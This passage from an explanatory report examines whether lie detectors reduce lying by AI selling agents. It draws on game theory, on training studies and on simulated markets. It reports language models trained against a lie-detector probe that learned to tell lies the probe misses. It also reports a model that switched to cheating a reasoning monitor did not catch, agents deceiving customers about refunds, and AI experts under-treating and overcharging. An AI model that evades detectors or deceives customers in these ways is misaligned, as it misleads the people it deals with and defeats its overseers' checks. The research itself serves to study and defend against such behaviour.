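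Lie detectors are easier to test in commerce because many claims about goods eventually prove true or false. A marketplace could use inspection reports and returns to measure a detector's errors on the kinds of lies its sellers tell. It would have to keep updating these tests as sellers adapted.

Finally, the buyer must be able to act on a warning. In *Thinking Out Loud*, the buyer's model had to decide what to do while a more capable seller was still trying to persuade it. An operator could instead set a fixed rule, such as withholding payment after a warning until an independent inspection confirms the seller's claim. The rule would block the payment even if the seller persuaded the model.

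## Does better lie detection lead to fewer lies?

Sellers that know about a lie detector may change how often they lie, so a detector that catches half their lies may not halve the number that get through. In some game-theoretic models of this response, better detection leads to more lies, while in others a detector that usually fails is enough to make everyone honest. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how much a caught liar loses compared with a seller that told the truth.

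### When a caught lie costs nothing

Suppose a seller has 1,000 jackets, 300 good and 700 bad. A buyer gains $10 from a good jacket and loses $10 on a bad one, so it buys any jacket that is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller wants to sell every jacket. It commits in advance to a policy for describing them, and the buyer knows the policy.

Without a detector, the seller does best by describing all 300 good jackets and 300 of the bad ones (43% of them) as good. A jacket described as good then has an even chance of being good, which is just enough for the buyer to take it, so the seller sells 600 jackets. If the seller lied any more often, the buyer would stop believing it.

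The buyer now gets a detector that catches half of all lies and never flags a true statement. If the seller kept its old policy, the buyer would reject the 150 flagged jackets, and two-thirds of the remaining 450 would be good. The buyer would accept worse odds than that, so the seller can lie more. It now calls 86% of the bad jackets good, which is 600 jackets. The detector catches 300 of these lies and misses the other 300, so the seller still sells 600 jackets and the buyer still gains nothing on average.

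This is an example of a general result that Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, prove for a sender and a receiver with opposed interests. If μ is the share of good jackets and p is the detection rate, the seller lies about this share of the bad ones:

μ / ((1 − μ)(1 − p))

With μ = 0.3, the share reaches 100% at a detection rate of 4/7, or about 57%. Above that rate, the seller cannot lie more often, and the buyer starts to gain. A buyer therefore has no reason to pay for a detector that catches fewer than 57% of lies.

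| Detection rate | Bad jackets called good | Good jackets called bad | Bad jackets sold | Buyer's average gain per jacket offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 0 | 300 | $0 |
| 25% | 400 | 0 | 300 | $0 |
| 50% | 600 | 0 | 300 | $0 |
| 57% | 700 | 0 | 300 | $0 |
| 80% | 667 | 167 | 167 | $1.33 |
| 90% | 677 | 232 | 91 | $2.09 |

A strong detector makes it profitable to call some good jackets bad, which explains the third column. If the detector flags the lie, the buyer learns that the jacket is good and buys it. If the detector misses the lie, the buyer can't tell the jacket from a bad one that the seller has honestly called bad, which helps to sell the bad one. Few real sellers would try this strategy. At a detection rate of 80%, a seller that called every jacket good would sell 140 bad jackets instead of 167.

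Lying increases because a caught liar is no worse off than an honest seller. A seller that calls a bad jacket good loses the sale if the buyer catches the lie, but it would also have lost the sale by telling the truth.

If the detector that catches half of lies also raises false alarms on 5% of true statements, the seller's sales fall from 600 to 570, but the buyer's average gain stays at zero. Vague language makes detection useless in this model. The seller can describe the 300 good jackets and 300 of the bad ones as "either good or bad" and honestly call the other 400 bad. It then sells 600 jackets without saying anything false. Min and Ederer also show that when quality has three or more levels, detection of any strength leaves both sides' payoffs unchanged. A caught lie then reveals that the description is false, but not necessarily what the truth is.

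### Can a seller commit to a rate of lying?

With no detector, the seller must admit that 400 jackets are bad to follow its policy, even though it could sell more by calling them good once the buyer trusts its descriptions. Min and Ederer therefore also consider a seller that follows its policy only some of the time.

If a seller can't commit at all and the detection rate is below 57%, the buyer has no reason to believe an unflagged claim that a jacket is good. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, it calls its good jackets bad and hopes the detector will expose the lie. At a detection rate of 50%, the seller sells 150 good jackets and no bad ones this way. Above 57%, the seller calls every jacket good and the buyer takes all those the detector doesn't flag. Further improvements in detection help the buyer but don't change how often the seller lies.

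Between these extremes, a better detector can hurt the buyer. Suppose the seller keeps to its policy one time in three. As the detection rate rises to just under 36%, the buyer's average gain climbs to $1.07 per jacket offered. At 36%, the seller's unflagged claims become just credible enough for it to exploit, and the buyer's gain drops to zero. It stays there until detection passes 57%.

Min and Ederer contrast their results with those of Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, who found in their 2018 paper *Communication with Detectable Deceit* that detection does reduce lying. In that model, too, the two sides share no interests, but the sender can't commit to a policy. Games of this kind usually have many equilibria. Dziuda and Salas got a single informative one by studying a special case and restricting what the receiver may conclude from unexpected messages, so their result depends on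 those restrictions as well as on the lack of commitment.

### When the two sides partly agree

Detection works better if the buyer can respond to a lie in a way that the seller dislikes more than the consequences of honesty. Suppose a supplier's agent advises a shop's agent on how many jackets to order, from 0 to 1,000. Only the supplier knows the demand. The shop wants its order to match demand. The supplier wants the shop to order 100 more than that, but not many more, because the supplier must take back unsold stock. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual order and the one it wants, measured in hundreds of jackets.

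If demand is 400 and the supplier says so, the shop orders 400. The supplier wanted an order of 500, so its loss is 1. If it instead claims that demand is 500 and the shop believes it, its loss is 0. But if the shop catches the lie and orders nothing, the supplier's loss is 25. Lying therefore lowers the supplier's expected loss only if the detection rate is below 1/25, or 4%.

*Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) works out when such responses can make every sender honest. Under one suitable rule, the shop orders nothing after catching a false claim of 500 or more, and 1,000 after catching a false claim below 500. The shop needs the second part because a supplier with no demand could claim 100, and an order of zero would leave it no worse off than telling the truth. The table gives the detection rates at which full honesty can be an equilibrium when suppliers make precise claims.

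| Extra jackets the supplier wants the shop to order | Detection rates that can support full honesty |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0% to 99.7%, or 100% |
| 100 | 4.2% to 98.4%, or 100% |
| 200 | 20% to 87%, or 100% |
| 250 | 50% or 100% |

Full honesty is impossible at detection rates just below 100% because some suppliers want the shop to catch them. If the shop orders 1,000 after catching a false low claim, a supplier with a demand of 900 can almost certainly get the order it wants by making such a claim. With perfect detection, the shop can safely order nothing after any lie. If suppliers can also make vague claims, such as "demand is at least 400", full honesty is possible at any detection rate above the lower limit, because the shop sceptically reads "at least 400" as exactly 400.

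These results show that an honest equilibrium exists, but agents may not reach it because there are others, including some in which many suppliers send the same message. The honest equilibrium also depends on what the shop would do if it caught a lie, even though nobody lies in that equilibrium. It is believable that the shop would order nothing from a caught liar, but ordering 1,000 jackets is harder to justify because the shop would have to assume that the liar was hiding the highest possible demand.

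The method fails in an ordinary sale where the buyer can only accept or refuse. The worst the buyer can do is refuse, and a seller who admitted that a jacket was bad would be refused anyway.

### Detectors that accuse too much or too little

A detector's errors also affect how often senders lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies a sender that always wants the receiver to guess wrong. In its example, a company has both real servers and decoys on its network. The company wants hackers to attack the decoys instead of the servers, so it may make a decoy look busy or a server look idle. Hackers sometimes notice the pretence, and sometimes suspect pretence where there is none.

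Suppose servers and decoys are equally common and either kind of mistake costs the hacker the same. Let f again be the false alarm rate. When p is greater than 1 − f, the company's signals are true with this probability:

p / (p + f)

When p is less than 1 − f, the probability is:

(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − f))

A detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 30% of true signals therefore leads to 75% true signals. One that catches 70% and wrongly flags 10% leads to only 25%, although the gap between the two rates is 60 points in both cases. With no false alarms, the second formula applies, and true signals fall from 33% to 9% as detection improves from 50% to 90%. Better detection therefore increases lying here too, even though this sender can't commit to a policy.

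More honest signaling doesn't necessarily leave the receiver better informed. In the numerical examples of Pawlick and colleagues, receivers did equally well with an aggressive detector and its cautious counterpart. A receiver that knows most signals are false can still learn from them by assuming the opposite.

The sender can also benefit from a better detector. When only 10% of the machines are decoys, hackers with a poor detector ignore it and attack every machine. With a good detector, they sometimes hold back, so fewer real servers are attacked. This model fits rivals that try to mislead each other about their plans better than it fits sales, because the seller of a good jacket wants the buyer to know that it is good.

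### Adding a penalty

In the 1,000-jacket example, suppose each sale is worth $10 to the seller and each caught lie costs it $40. If the buyer accepts unflagged claims, another lie is profitable only while p is below 0.20, the break-even rate from the earliest examples. Below that rate, the seller lies as often as the buyer will tolerate, so its lying rises with detection, from 43% of bad jackets to almost 54%. Above 0.20, the seller stops lying completely. The buyer then gets all 300 good jackets and no bad ones, and its average gain rises from zero to $3 per jacket offered.

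| Penalty for a caught lie | Detection rate at which lying stops | Bad jackets called good just below that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | – |
| $10 | 50% | 86% |
| $40 | 20% | 54% |
| $90 | 10% | 48% |
| $190 | 5% | 45% |

In such a market, lying would increase as detection improved from 5% to 19%, then stop if detection improved by another two percentage points. Someone who saw only the increase might conclude that better detection was backfiring.

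The lying rates are the same if the seller decides jacket by jacket instead of committing to a policy, but the buyer responds differently. As in the inspection game, each side acts partly at random. With a $40 penalty and a 10% detection rate, the seller lies about 48% of bad jackets and the buyer accepts 44% of unflagged claims. If the detection rate rises to 15%, the seller lies about slightly more bad jackets, 50%, but the buyer accepts 71% of unflagged claims. Better detection therefore helps sellers of good jackets even though lies become more common.

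### Punishing false statements or false beliefs

Penalizing lies requires defining what is punished. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) distinguishes a lying cost, which depends on how far a statement's literal meaning is from the truth, from a deception cost, which depends on how far the receiver's belief is from what the sender knows.

In a simple version of the model, a seller knows the quality of its jacket, and a standard test gives the jacket a score equal to its quality plus luck. The seller then publishes a rating. The lying cost grows with the square of the gap between the rating and the test score, and the deception cost grows with the square of the gap between the buyer's estimate and the true quality. A seller whose jacket scored above its true quality can therefore mislead the buyer by reporting the score accurately.

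In the table, luck varies as much as quality does. Exaggeration is the average amount by which the rating exceeds true quality, measured in standard deviations of quality.

| Weight on lying | Weight on deception | Exaggeration | Buyer's remaining uncertainty (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 15% |

If the seller faces only a lying cost, doubling that cost halves exaggeration but gives the buyer no new information, because the buyer could already subtract the predictable exaggeration. A lying cost also gives the seller no reason to correct its rating for luck, but a deception cost does. The seller then exaggerates more, but the buyer learns more because the rating contains much less luck.

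Punishing false statements more heavily can therefore make misleading truths worse. In the last two rows, doubling the penalty for lying triples the buyer's uncertainty because the seller stays closer to its test score even when it knows the score is misleading. This happens only if the seller previously had some reason to correct false impressions.

When people mislead others, they seem to prefer to do it without lying. *Deceptive Communication*, an experiment with human senders and receivers, found that senders preferred evasion to direct lies, particularly when they could tell part of the truth. AI agents may not share people's dislike of lying, but penalizing only false statements would give them a similar preference.

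Counting false statements can also exaggerate how much buyers are misled. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses a sender who loses more by telling a bigger lie. Senders with low quality inflate their claims, but each level of quality leads to a different claim, so the receiver can work out the truth. Different levels of quality lead to the same claim only at the top of the scale.

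Bertomeu and Cheynel find that a combined rule, which reduces the punishment for a false statement that misleads nobody and increases it for one that misleads someone, can work better than separate penalties. When the penalty for deception is very high, such a rule can bring the buyer close to full information while the seller's average penalties approach zero. However, it is difficult to measure what the buyer believed. A buyer agent could record its estimate of a jacket's quality before paying, but if it were compensated for large errors, it would have a reason to record a false estimate.

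### One-off sales, repeat business and deposits

A one-off sale between strangers, with no penalty for lying, is closest to the model in which the seller can't commit. The seller loses nothing by calling every jacket good, and detection helps only by letting the buyer reject more of the bad ones. In the jacket example, a detector must catch more than 57% of lies before the buyer can trust an unflagged claim. Detectors that see only the conversation can't be relied on to catch that many lies about facts only the seller knows.

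An operator that uses the same agent in thousands of one-off sales resembles the seller that commits to a policy if buyers can see from marketplace statistics how often the agent lies, or can verify a fixed policy by attestation. Min and Ederer prove that, at any given detection rate, more commitment never hurts the sender (here, the seller) and never helps the receiver (the buyer). Even when buyers know the agent's policy exactly, it may include as many lies as they will tolerate.

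In repeated trade, a caught liar loses future sales. The two sides also share an interest in continuing to deal, so the supplier and the shop are a better model than the seller of 1,000 jackets. Better detection should then reduce the lies that buyers can later identify, but other lies may take their place. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021) reports a repeated game in which the uninformed party could discover some lies afterwards but could never prove others. When people could build a reputation, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. The experiment involved people, but an operator that keeps whichever AI agent earns the most repeat business would favour agents that make the same switch.

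Better detection is most likely to reduce lying in trade backed by deposits, which best fits the model with a penalty. A seller caught lying loses its deposit even if it never meets the buyer again. The deposit must be large enough for the detector in use, and whoever holds it must be able to establish that the seller lied. If the rules cover only false statements, a seller can truthfully advertise the waterproof outer fabric of a jacket that leaks at the seams and keep its deposit.

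## Does training against a lie detector produce honesty or evasion?

The sellers in these models choose what to say, but the detector doesn't change what they are inclined to say. A developer can also use a detector's verdicts to decide which answers to reinforce in training. The agent then carries the resulting habits into later sales, including those where nobody is checking.

Suppose training gives an answer 1 point if it is true, 2 points if it is a lie that the detector misses, and −1 point if it is a lie that the detector catches. The undetected lie scores highest because whoever judges the answers likes what it says and doesn't know that it is false. If the detector catches a share p of lies and the agent can't tell which ones, a lie earns on average:

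2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This falls below 1, the score for the truth, once p exceeds one-third. But a detector catches some kinds of lie more often than others. If it catches one kind only 10% of the time, those lies earn 1.7 points on average, however well it does on the rest. Training that rewards passing the detector therefore rewards hard-to-detect lies more than honesty. The model becomes honest only if it never produces such lies during training or something stops it from adopting them.

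### An experiment with a detector in the training labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used these scores to train small versions of Meta's Llama model, mainly one with 8 billion parameters. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question and two answers, one of which contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

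The detector affected the training only through the labels:

1. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, learned to recognise lies from 5% of the examples, whose true labels it was given.
2. The probe checked the answers in the remaining examples. In the scenario, flagged answers go to expensive experts who prefer the truth, and the rest go to cheap labellers who prefer a lie if they don't notice it.
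3. A formula stood in for both groups. It preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, but its own formula yields 12%.)
4. The model trained on these preferences.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each question, and a second model trained on the preferences scores them. DPO trains the model only on the answer pairs already in the dataset. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained models lied.

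| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With the 95% detector, GRPO made the model more honest. With the 57% detector, it produced a model that nearly always lied and almost always got past the detector. An agent that lied blindly against that detector would have averaged only 0.29 points, compared with 1 point for honesty, so the model must have learned which lies would pass.

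### What favoured honesty

A high detection rate did the most to make models honest. Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers once the detection rate fell below a tipping point, which the paper gives as about 60% in one place and 70% to 75% in others. When the detector misses very few lies, the scoring model sees too few missed lies to learn what they have in common. A better scoring model needs fewer examples, and when Cundy and Gleave trained theirs on the true scores, the trained models became honest only when detection exceeded about 75%. They recommend a detection rate above 90%.

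Keeping the model close to the original also favoured honesty. GRPO applies a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those of a reference model, which in this experiment rarely lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, weakening the penalty produced a model that told undetected lies in about 90% of its answers, while strengthening it brought lying close to zero. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. It would presumably help little if the reference model already lied often.

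Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and the share rose gradually as detection got worse. A GRPO model can try several lies per question and learn which score well. A DPO model is trained on one fixed lie and one fixed truth per question, so it tends to learn how often the labellers prefer lies overall. But developers have a reason to prefer methods like GRPO, which usually produce more capable models.

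The sudden change under GRPO fits a theoretical argument in *The Policy Cliff* (2025) that a change in rewards can abruptly move a model to a quite different strategy. The paper discusses an experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat in the model's written reasoning. The model switched to a form of cheating that the monitor missed, rather than gradually becoming more honest.

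### Has the result held for larger models?

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Alibaba's Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Greater size could have made undetected lies more or less common, because larger models are easier for a probe to read but also better at exploiting whatever the labellers miss. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the labelling data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend held whenever the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and was less clear below that.

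So a high detection rate still favours honesty, and size seems to help. But 14% is high given a detector that catches 99% of lies. If the detector had stayed that accurate, undetected lies would have made up at most 1% of answers, even from a model that always lied. The lies that survive training seem to be mostly ones the detector misses.

A high detection rate is also harder to achieve when the detector was trained on a different kind of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on two other collections of true and false statements and set them to catch 90% of the lies in the original dataset. The trained models told roughly as many undetected lies as before, but the probes raised many more false alarms.

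| Model | False alarms, matching data | False alarms, other data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

In the earlier payoff example, where an accusation costs a seller 40, a false alarm rate of 43% would cost an honest seller about 17 per statement. Lying would cost more, so honesty would still be the better choice, but few sellers, honest or not, could afford to stay in the market.

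Training detectors on more lies may not solve this. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to recognise lies told by other models. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors did barely better than similar models that were only given instructions, and larger models with instructions often beat them.

### Training on deception in dialogue

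These experiments tested single replies to single questions, but a seller can mislead a buyer over a whole conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had an agent persuade a buyer to view a house. A language model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house before and after the conversation, and a score measured how far those beliefs had moved from the truth. The score had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deception, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

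Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for misleading the buyer. Its deception score fell from 0.42 to 0.11, a larger drop than with any other method, but its sales-task score also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues cut deception only to 0.25 but left the task score at 0.52. An operator who cared mainly about sales would therefore probably choose the less honest agent.

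This training resembles training against a lie detector with a very high detection rate, because the model that judged the conversations knew the true facts about the house, which a buyer's detector would not know. The researchers also used the same measure for training and testing, so part of the improvement may be specific to that measure.

Another study trained agents on two signals and got a different result from each. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test of 112 customer-service cases. In many of them, the customer is entitled to something the company would rather not give, such as a refund. The agent first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. It then talks to a simulated customer, with private instructions that describe the company's interest but don't mention lying. The researchers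 count its false claims in that conversation as lies only if it answered the first question correctly, which rules out ignorance.

Among 18 models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied under this pressure, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. The customer's initial trust hardly affected how often agents lied, but among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded with a distrustful customer, compared with 58% with a trusting one.

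The researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a selection of its own conversations. In one version, they kept conversations in which the customer received what it was owed. In the other, they selected conversations by a judge's verdict on whether the agent had lied.

| How the researchers selected conversations | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer got what it was owed | Lies under pressure | 51% | 40% |
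| Judge found no lie | Lies under pressure | 47% | 45% |
| Judge found no lie | Lies that succeeded | 41% | 76% |
| Judge found a lie | Lies that succeeded | 41% | 77% |

Only the first change in the frequency of lying was statistically clear. Selecting honest conversations by the judge's verdict hardly reduced lying, but the remaining lies succeeded more often. Success rose just as much when the researchers selected for lies, so the increase does not show that the model learned to fool its judge. Something about fine-tuning on these conversations seems to have caused the increase. The success figures come from conversations in which the agent was under no pressure to lie. Other models rarely lied in those, so the percentages probably rest on few cases. When the agent was under pressure, customers caught about as many lies as before.

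In both studies, the clearest gains in honesty came from signals about whether the customer ended up with true beliefs or with the refund it was owed. That is some reason to reward outcomes instead of the absence of detected lies. But the studies used different training methods, and reinforcement learning on outcomes made no clear difference in KnownLieBench after 50 training steps.

### Markets can train agents without meaning to

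A lie detector can have this effect without being built into a training program. Cundy and Gleave note that giving labellers an alarm for possible lies amounts to the same training. A buyer with a detector is in much the same position as those labellers. It prefers a seller whose false claim it believes to one that admits a fault, and it avoids a seller it catches lying. If operators keep the agents that sell best, they reward undetected lies most, honesty second and caught lies least, the same order as in the experiment.

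A single round of selection can still greatly increase the share of honest agents. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* considers a developer whose attempts to train an aligned model fail 90% of the time, and who has a good but imperfect test. Similarly, suppose 10 of 100 selling agents are honest, and a marketplace's test passes 90% of honest agents and 10% of liars. Nine honest agents and nine liars pass, so the honest share rises from 10% to 50%.

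What happens next depends on why those nine liars passed. If they passed by luck, a second test would remove about eight of them and leave the market 90% honest. If they tell lies that the test misses, all nine would pass again. If each also sold enough to be copied twice as often as an honest agent, liars would make up two-thirds of the next generation. The test would then select for undetected lying, as GRPO did.

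Ordinary markets also lack two of the conditions that favoured honesty. Operators learn from their agents' own sales, as GRPO learns from a model's own answers, and they have no reason to keep an agent close to an honest original. Selection among whole agents is much slower than GRPO, which used 150,000 answers in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, but a busy marketplace would soon make that many sales. A marketplace could keep agents close to an honest original by admitting only those that match an audited version, but this would delay improvements.

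How buyers respond to an alarm affects what operators learn from it. A buyer that orders an inspection rewards a wrongly flagged seller for having told the truth. A buyer that walks away teaches sellers to avoid alarms, whether or not they are honest. Cundy and Gleave tested walking away by rejecting every flagged answer without expert review. In preliminary results, lying became more common again at detection rates above 90%, where false alarms were frequent. Hollinsworth and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches when false alarms were rare.

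### Keeping a detector in reserve

When a detector flags fewer answers, agents may have become honest or may have learned to evade it. The detector used to train the GRPO model would have scored it as almost perfectly honest, although it lied in 93% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave detected the lying because they had GPT-4o judge the answers separately and did not use its verdicts in training. They recommend keeping some monitoring out of training to catch such evasion.

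A marketplace could do the same by letting buyers use one detector and running another itself on a sample of past sales. If the first raised fewer alarms while the second raised as many as before, sellers would probably be evading the first. The comparison works best if the detectors make different mistakes. Two probes trained on the same examples might miss the same lies.

Withholding a detector also has drawbacks. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* describes a dilemma for developers, in which leaving a known fault in a model may be unsafe, but training against the monitor that found it may favour deception that is harder to detect. In a market, buyers would keep losing money to lies that the withheld detector could have caught.

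Withholding a detector can even make evasion more likely. Suppose two detectors each catch 60% of lies and make independent mistakes. Together they catch 84%, in the range where Cundy and Gleave's models were mostly honest. With only one, detection stays at 60%, about the level where those models lied most of the time. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. A detector that raises detection from 60% to 84% probably belongs in use, and a reserve detector could be one that is too slow or expensive to run on every sale.

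The reserve detector also becomes less effective if the marketplace acts on its results too directly. If the marketplace bans every agent this detector flags, only the agents it misses remain, and operators copy them. Publishing only the average result for the whole market would give operators much less information about which agents to copy, but the marketplace would then have to let some agents it suspects keep operating.

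Random inspections avoid part of this problem, because a seller can't predict them. In Cundy and Gleave's main experiment, where half the answers were lies, a detector that caught 80% of lies with 1% false alarms would have sent 40.5% of answers to experts. Checking the same number at random would have caught 40.5% of lies, which is above the one-third needed to make honesty score higher than lying. Random checks do much worse than the detector when lies are rare. If 1% of statements were lies, the detector would flag 1.8% of statements and catch 80% of the lies, until sellers adapted. Checking 1.8% of statements at random would catch only 1.8% of the lies.

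## Has verification made honesty pay in simulated markets of AI agents?

Two simulations test most directly whether checks reduce liars' sales or lead them to stop lying. In one, AI agents sell expert services, and customers can check which service they received. In the other, AI agents sell goods, and the marketplace lowers the reputation of sellers that receive too many complaints.

### A market for expert services

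A driver whose car makes a strange noise may not know whether it needs a cheap adjustment or an expensive repair. Even afterwards, the driver may be unable to tell whether the expensive repair was necessary. Economists call services like this credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market for them in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both sides. Four experts compete for four customers:

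- Each customer has a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which.
- A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems. An expensive treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds.
- Each expert posts a price for each treatment. Customers compare prices and choose an expert, or stay away and receive 1.6.
- The expert diagnoses the problem, chooses a treatment and charges one of its two prices. The customer receives 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays either way.

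An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving the expensive one for a small problem (over-treatment), or charging the expensive price for the cheap treatment (overcharging). Erlei and Meub compared three rules, each of which allows some of these frauds.

| Rule | What the expert must do | Frauds still possible |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | All three |
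| Verifiable treatment | Charge the price of the treatment it gave | Under-treatment and over-treatment |
| Liability | Solve the problem | Over-treatment and overcharging |

Liability works here without fines or courts, because the simulation gives experts no way to leave a problem unsolved.

### Why verifiable treatment should double income

Without a rule, a self-interested expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the price of the expensive one. The cheap treatment solves half of all problems, so it is worth 5 to the average customer. At a price of 4, the customer would expect to gain only 1 and would stay away, so competing experts charge 3. Each customer then earns 2 on average and each expert earns 1, for a total of 12 across the eight agents.

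If customers can verify the treatment, they can tell from an expert's prices what it is likely to do. An expert that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one has a markup of 1 either way. It gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment, and the theory assumes that in that case it chooses the right one. Customers then pay 5 on average, have every problem solved and earn 5. Experts still earn 1, and total income rises to 24.

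Income doubles because an honest treatment creates an average gain of 6, which is the 10 the customer receives minus an average cost of 4. Under-treating everyone creates an average gain of only 3, because every treatment costs 2 but only half of them solve the problem.

The prediction depends on customers comparing markups. An expert that charges 3 and 6 looks cheaper than one that charges 3 and 7, but it earns 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one. A customer who understands this will expect under-treatment and choose the expert that charges 3 and 7.

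Liability should also produce a total of 24. Experts would charge 5 whatever they did, losing 1 on big problems and gaining 3 on small ones.

### What the agents did

Erlei and Meub tested experts under four conditions. Default experts had no stated goal, selfish experts had to maximise their own payoff, fair experts had to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, and joint-payoff experts had to maximise the combined payoff of expert and customer.

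In one-round markets with no rule, customers stayed away from every kind of expert except the joint-payoff ones, which charged so little that they lost money. With liability, every customer took part, whatever the experts' goal. Default and selfish experts still overcharged when they could, but this only moved money from customers to experts.

When treatment was verifiable, no customer chose the selfish experts, who charged 5 and 9 on average. Those prices gave equal markups, so the experts had nothing to gain from cheating, but they planned widespread fraud anyway. Default experts charged 4 and 7, which made under-treatment more profitable, yet every customer chose one. A customer who pays 4 and is under-treated can expect to earn 1, less than the 1.6 for staying away.

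Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets. In some, customers could recognise experts they had used before. They did not test liability, so its effect on repeated trade is unknown. Prices fell in the early rounds, and most customers took part. Each arrow in the table shows the change from no rule to verifiable treatment.

| Experts | Customers recognise experts | Big problems under-treated | Reported total income per round | Income with an even mix of problems |
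|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No | 100% → 100% | 14.6 → 8.0 | 10.7 → 11.9 |
| Default | Yes | 87% → 99% | 20.2 → 15.2 | 12.7 → 12.0 |
| Selfish | No | 100% → 97% | 15.2 → 9.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 |
| Selfish | Yes | 100% → 100% | 9.8 → 12.6 | 10.8 → 12.0 |
| Fair | No | 2% → 0% | 22.2 → 19.6 | 21.7 → 20.0 |
| Fair | Yes | 5% → 2% | 21.4 → 21.0 | 21.3 → 21.3 |
| Joint-payoff | No | 6% → 3% | 21.7 → 23.5 | 22.5 → 23.1 |
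| Joint-payoff | Yes | 3% → 13% | 21.4 → 21.2 | 21.0 → 21.1 |

The reported incomes are misleading because the mix of big and small problems seems to have differed between conditions, and a market with more small problems earns more however its experts behave. When treatment was verifiable but customers could not recognise experts, default experts under-treated every big problem. Customers paid 2.70 per treatment and kept about 1.32, so the treatment must have worked only about 40% of the time, which means that about 60% of the problems were big. By the same calculation, about 27% were big when customers could recognise default experts and the experts faced no rule.

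The last column removes this effect by combining each market's reported rates of participation and fraud with an even mix of problems. With that mix, verifiable treatment changed total income by less than 2. Income in markets of default and selfish experts stayed near 12, the total that theory predicts with no rule. Erlei and Meub conclude that verifiability often lowers income in such markets, but much of the drop may come from the mix of problems.

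### Why checking the treatment didn't help

Customers looked at prices and ignored markups, and the cheating experts neither lost sales nor became honest. In the verifiable market without recognition, the default experts that won customers charged an average of 2.73 for the cheap treatment and 5.49 for the expensive one, so they made a small profit on the first and would have lost money on the second. An honest expert charging 3 and 7 would have looked more expensive for both treatments, although its service would have been worth 5 to a customer, compared with only about 2.3 for theirs.

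The rule stopped overcharging. In the market with no rule and no recognition, default experts had overcharged for 62% of treatments. Under the rule, customers of default and selfish experts paid between 1.2 and 2 less per treatment. Verification took away some of the profit from cheating, but the experts continued to under-treat because the rule allowed it.

Letting customers recognise experts had small and mixed effects. When there was no rule, it reduced under-treatment by default experts but not by selfish ones. Customers of selfish experts paid about 4.1 for a treatment that solved half their problems, so they could expect to earn only 0.9, yet most still took part.

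Recognition also seems to have encouraged over-treatment, a fraud that customers are less likely to notice. With no rule, joint-payoff experts under-treated 6% of big problems when customers couldn't recognise the experts and 3% when they could, but over-treatment of small problems rose from 9% to 32%. Customers notice under-treatment because the problem remains, but over-treatment fixes the problem and gives them no reason to blame the expert. With no rule, fair experts also planned more over-treatment when customers could recognise them, but they planned less when treatment was verifiable.

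People benefited more from verification than AI agents did. Erlei and Meub compare their results with a 2011 laboratory experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, in which people played the same game. Making treatment verifiable cut under-treatment from 73% to 53%, or from 64% to 36% when customers could recognise experts. Human experts charged more than most of the AI experts, and those who had customers served about 1.5 each, compared with about three for default AI experts. An AI expert with slightly lower prices could therefore take most of the market, even if it cheated.

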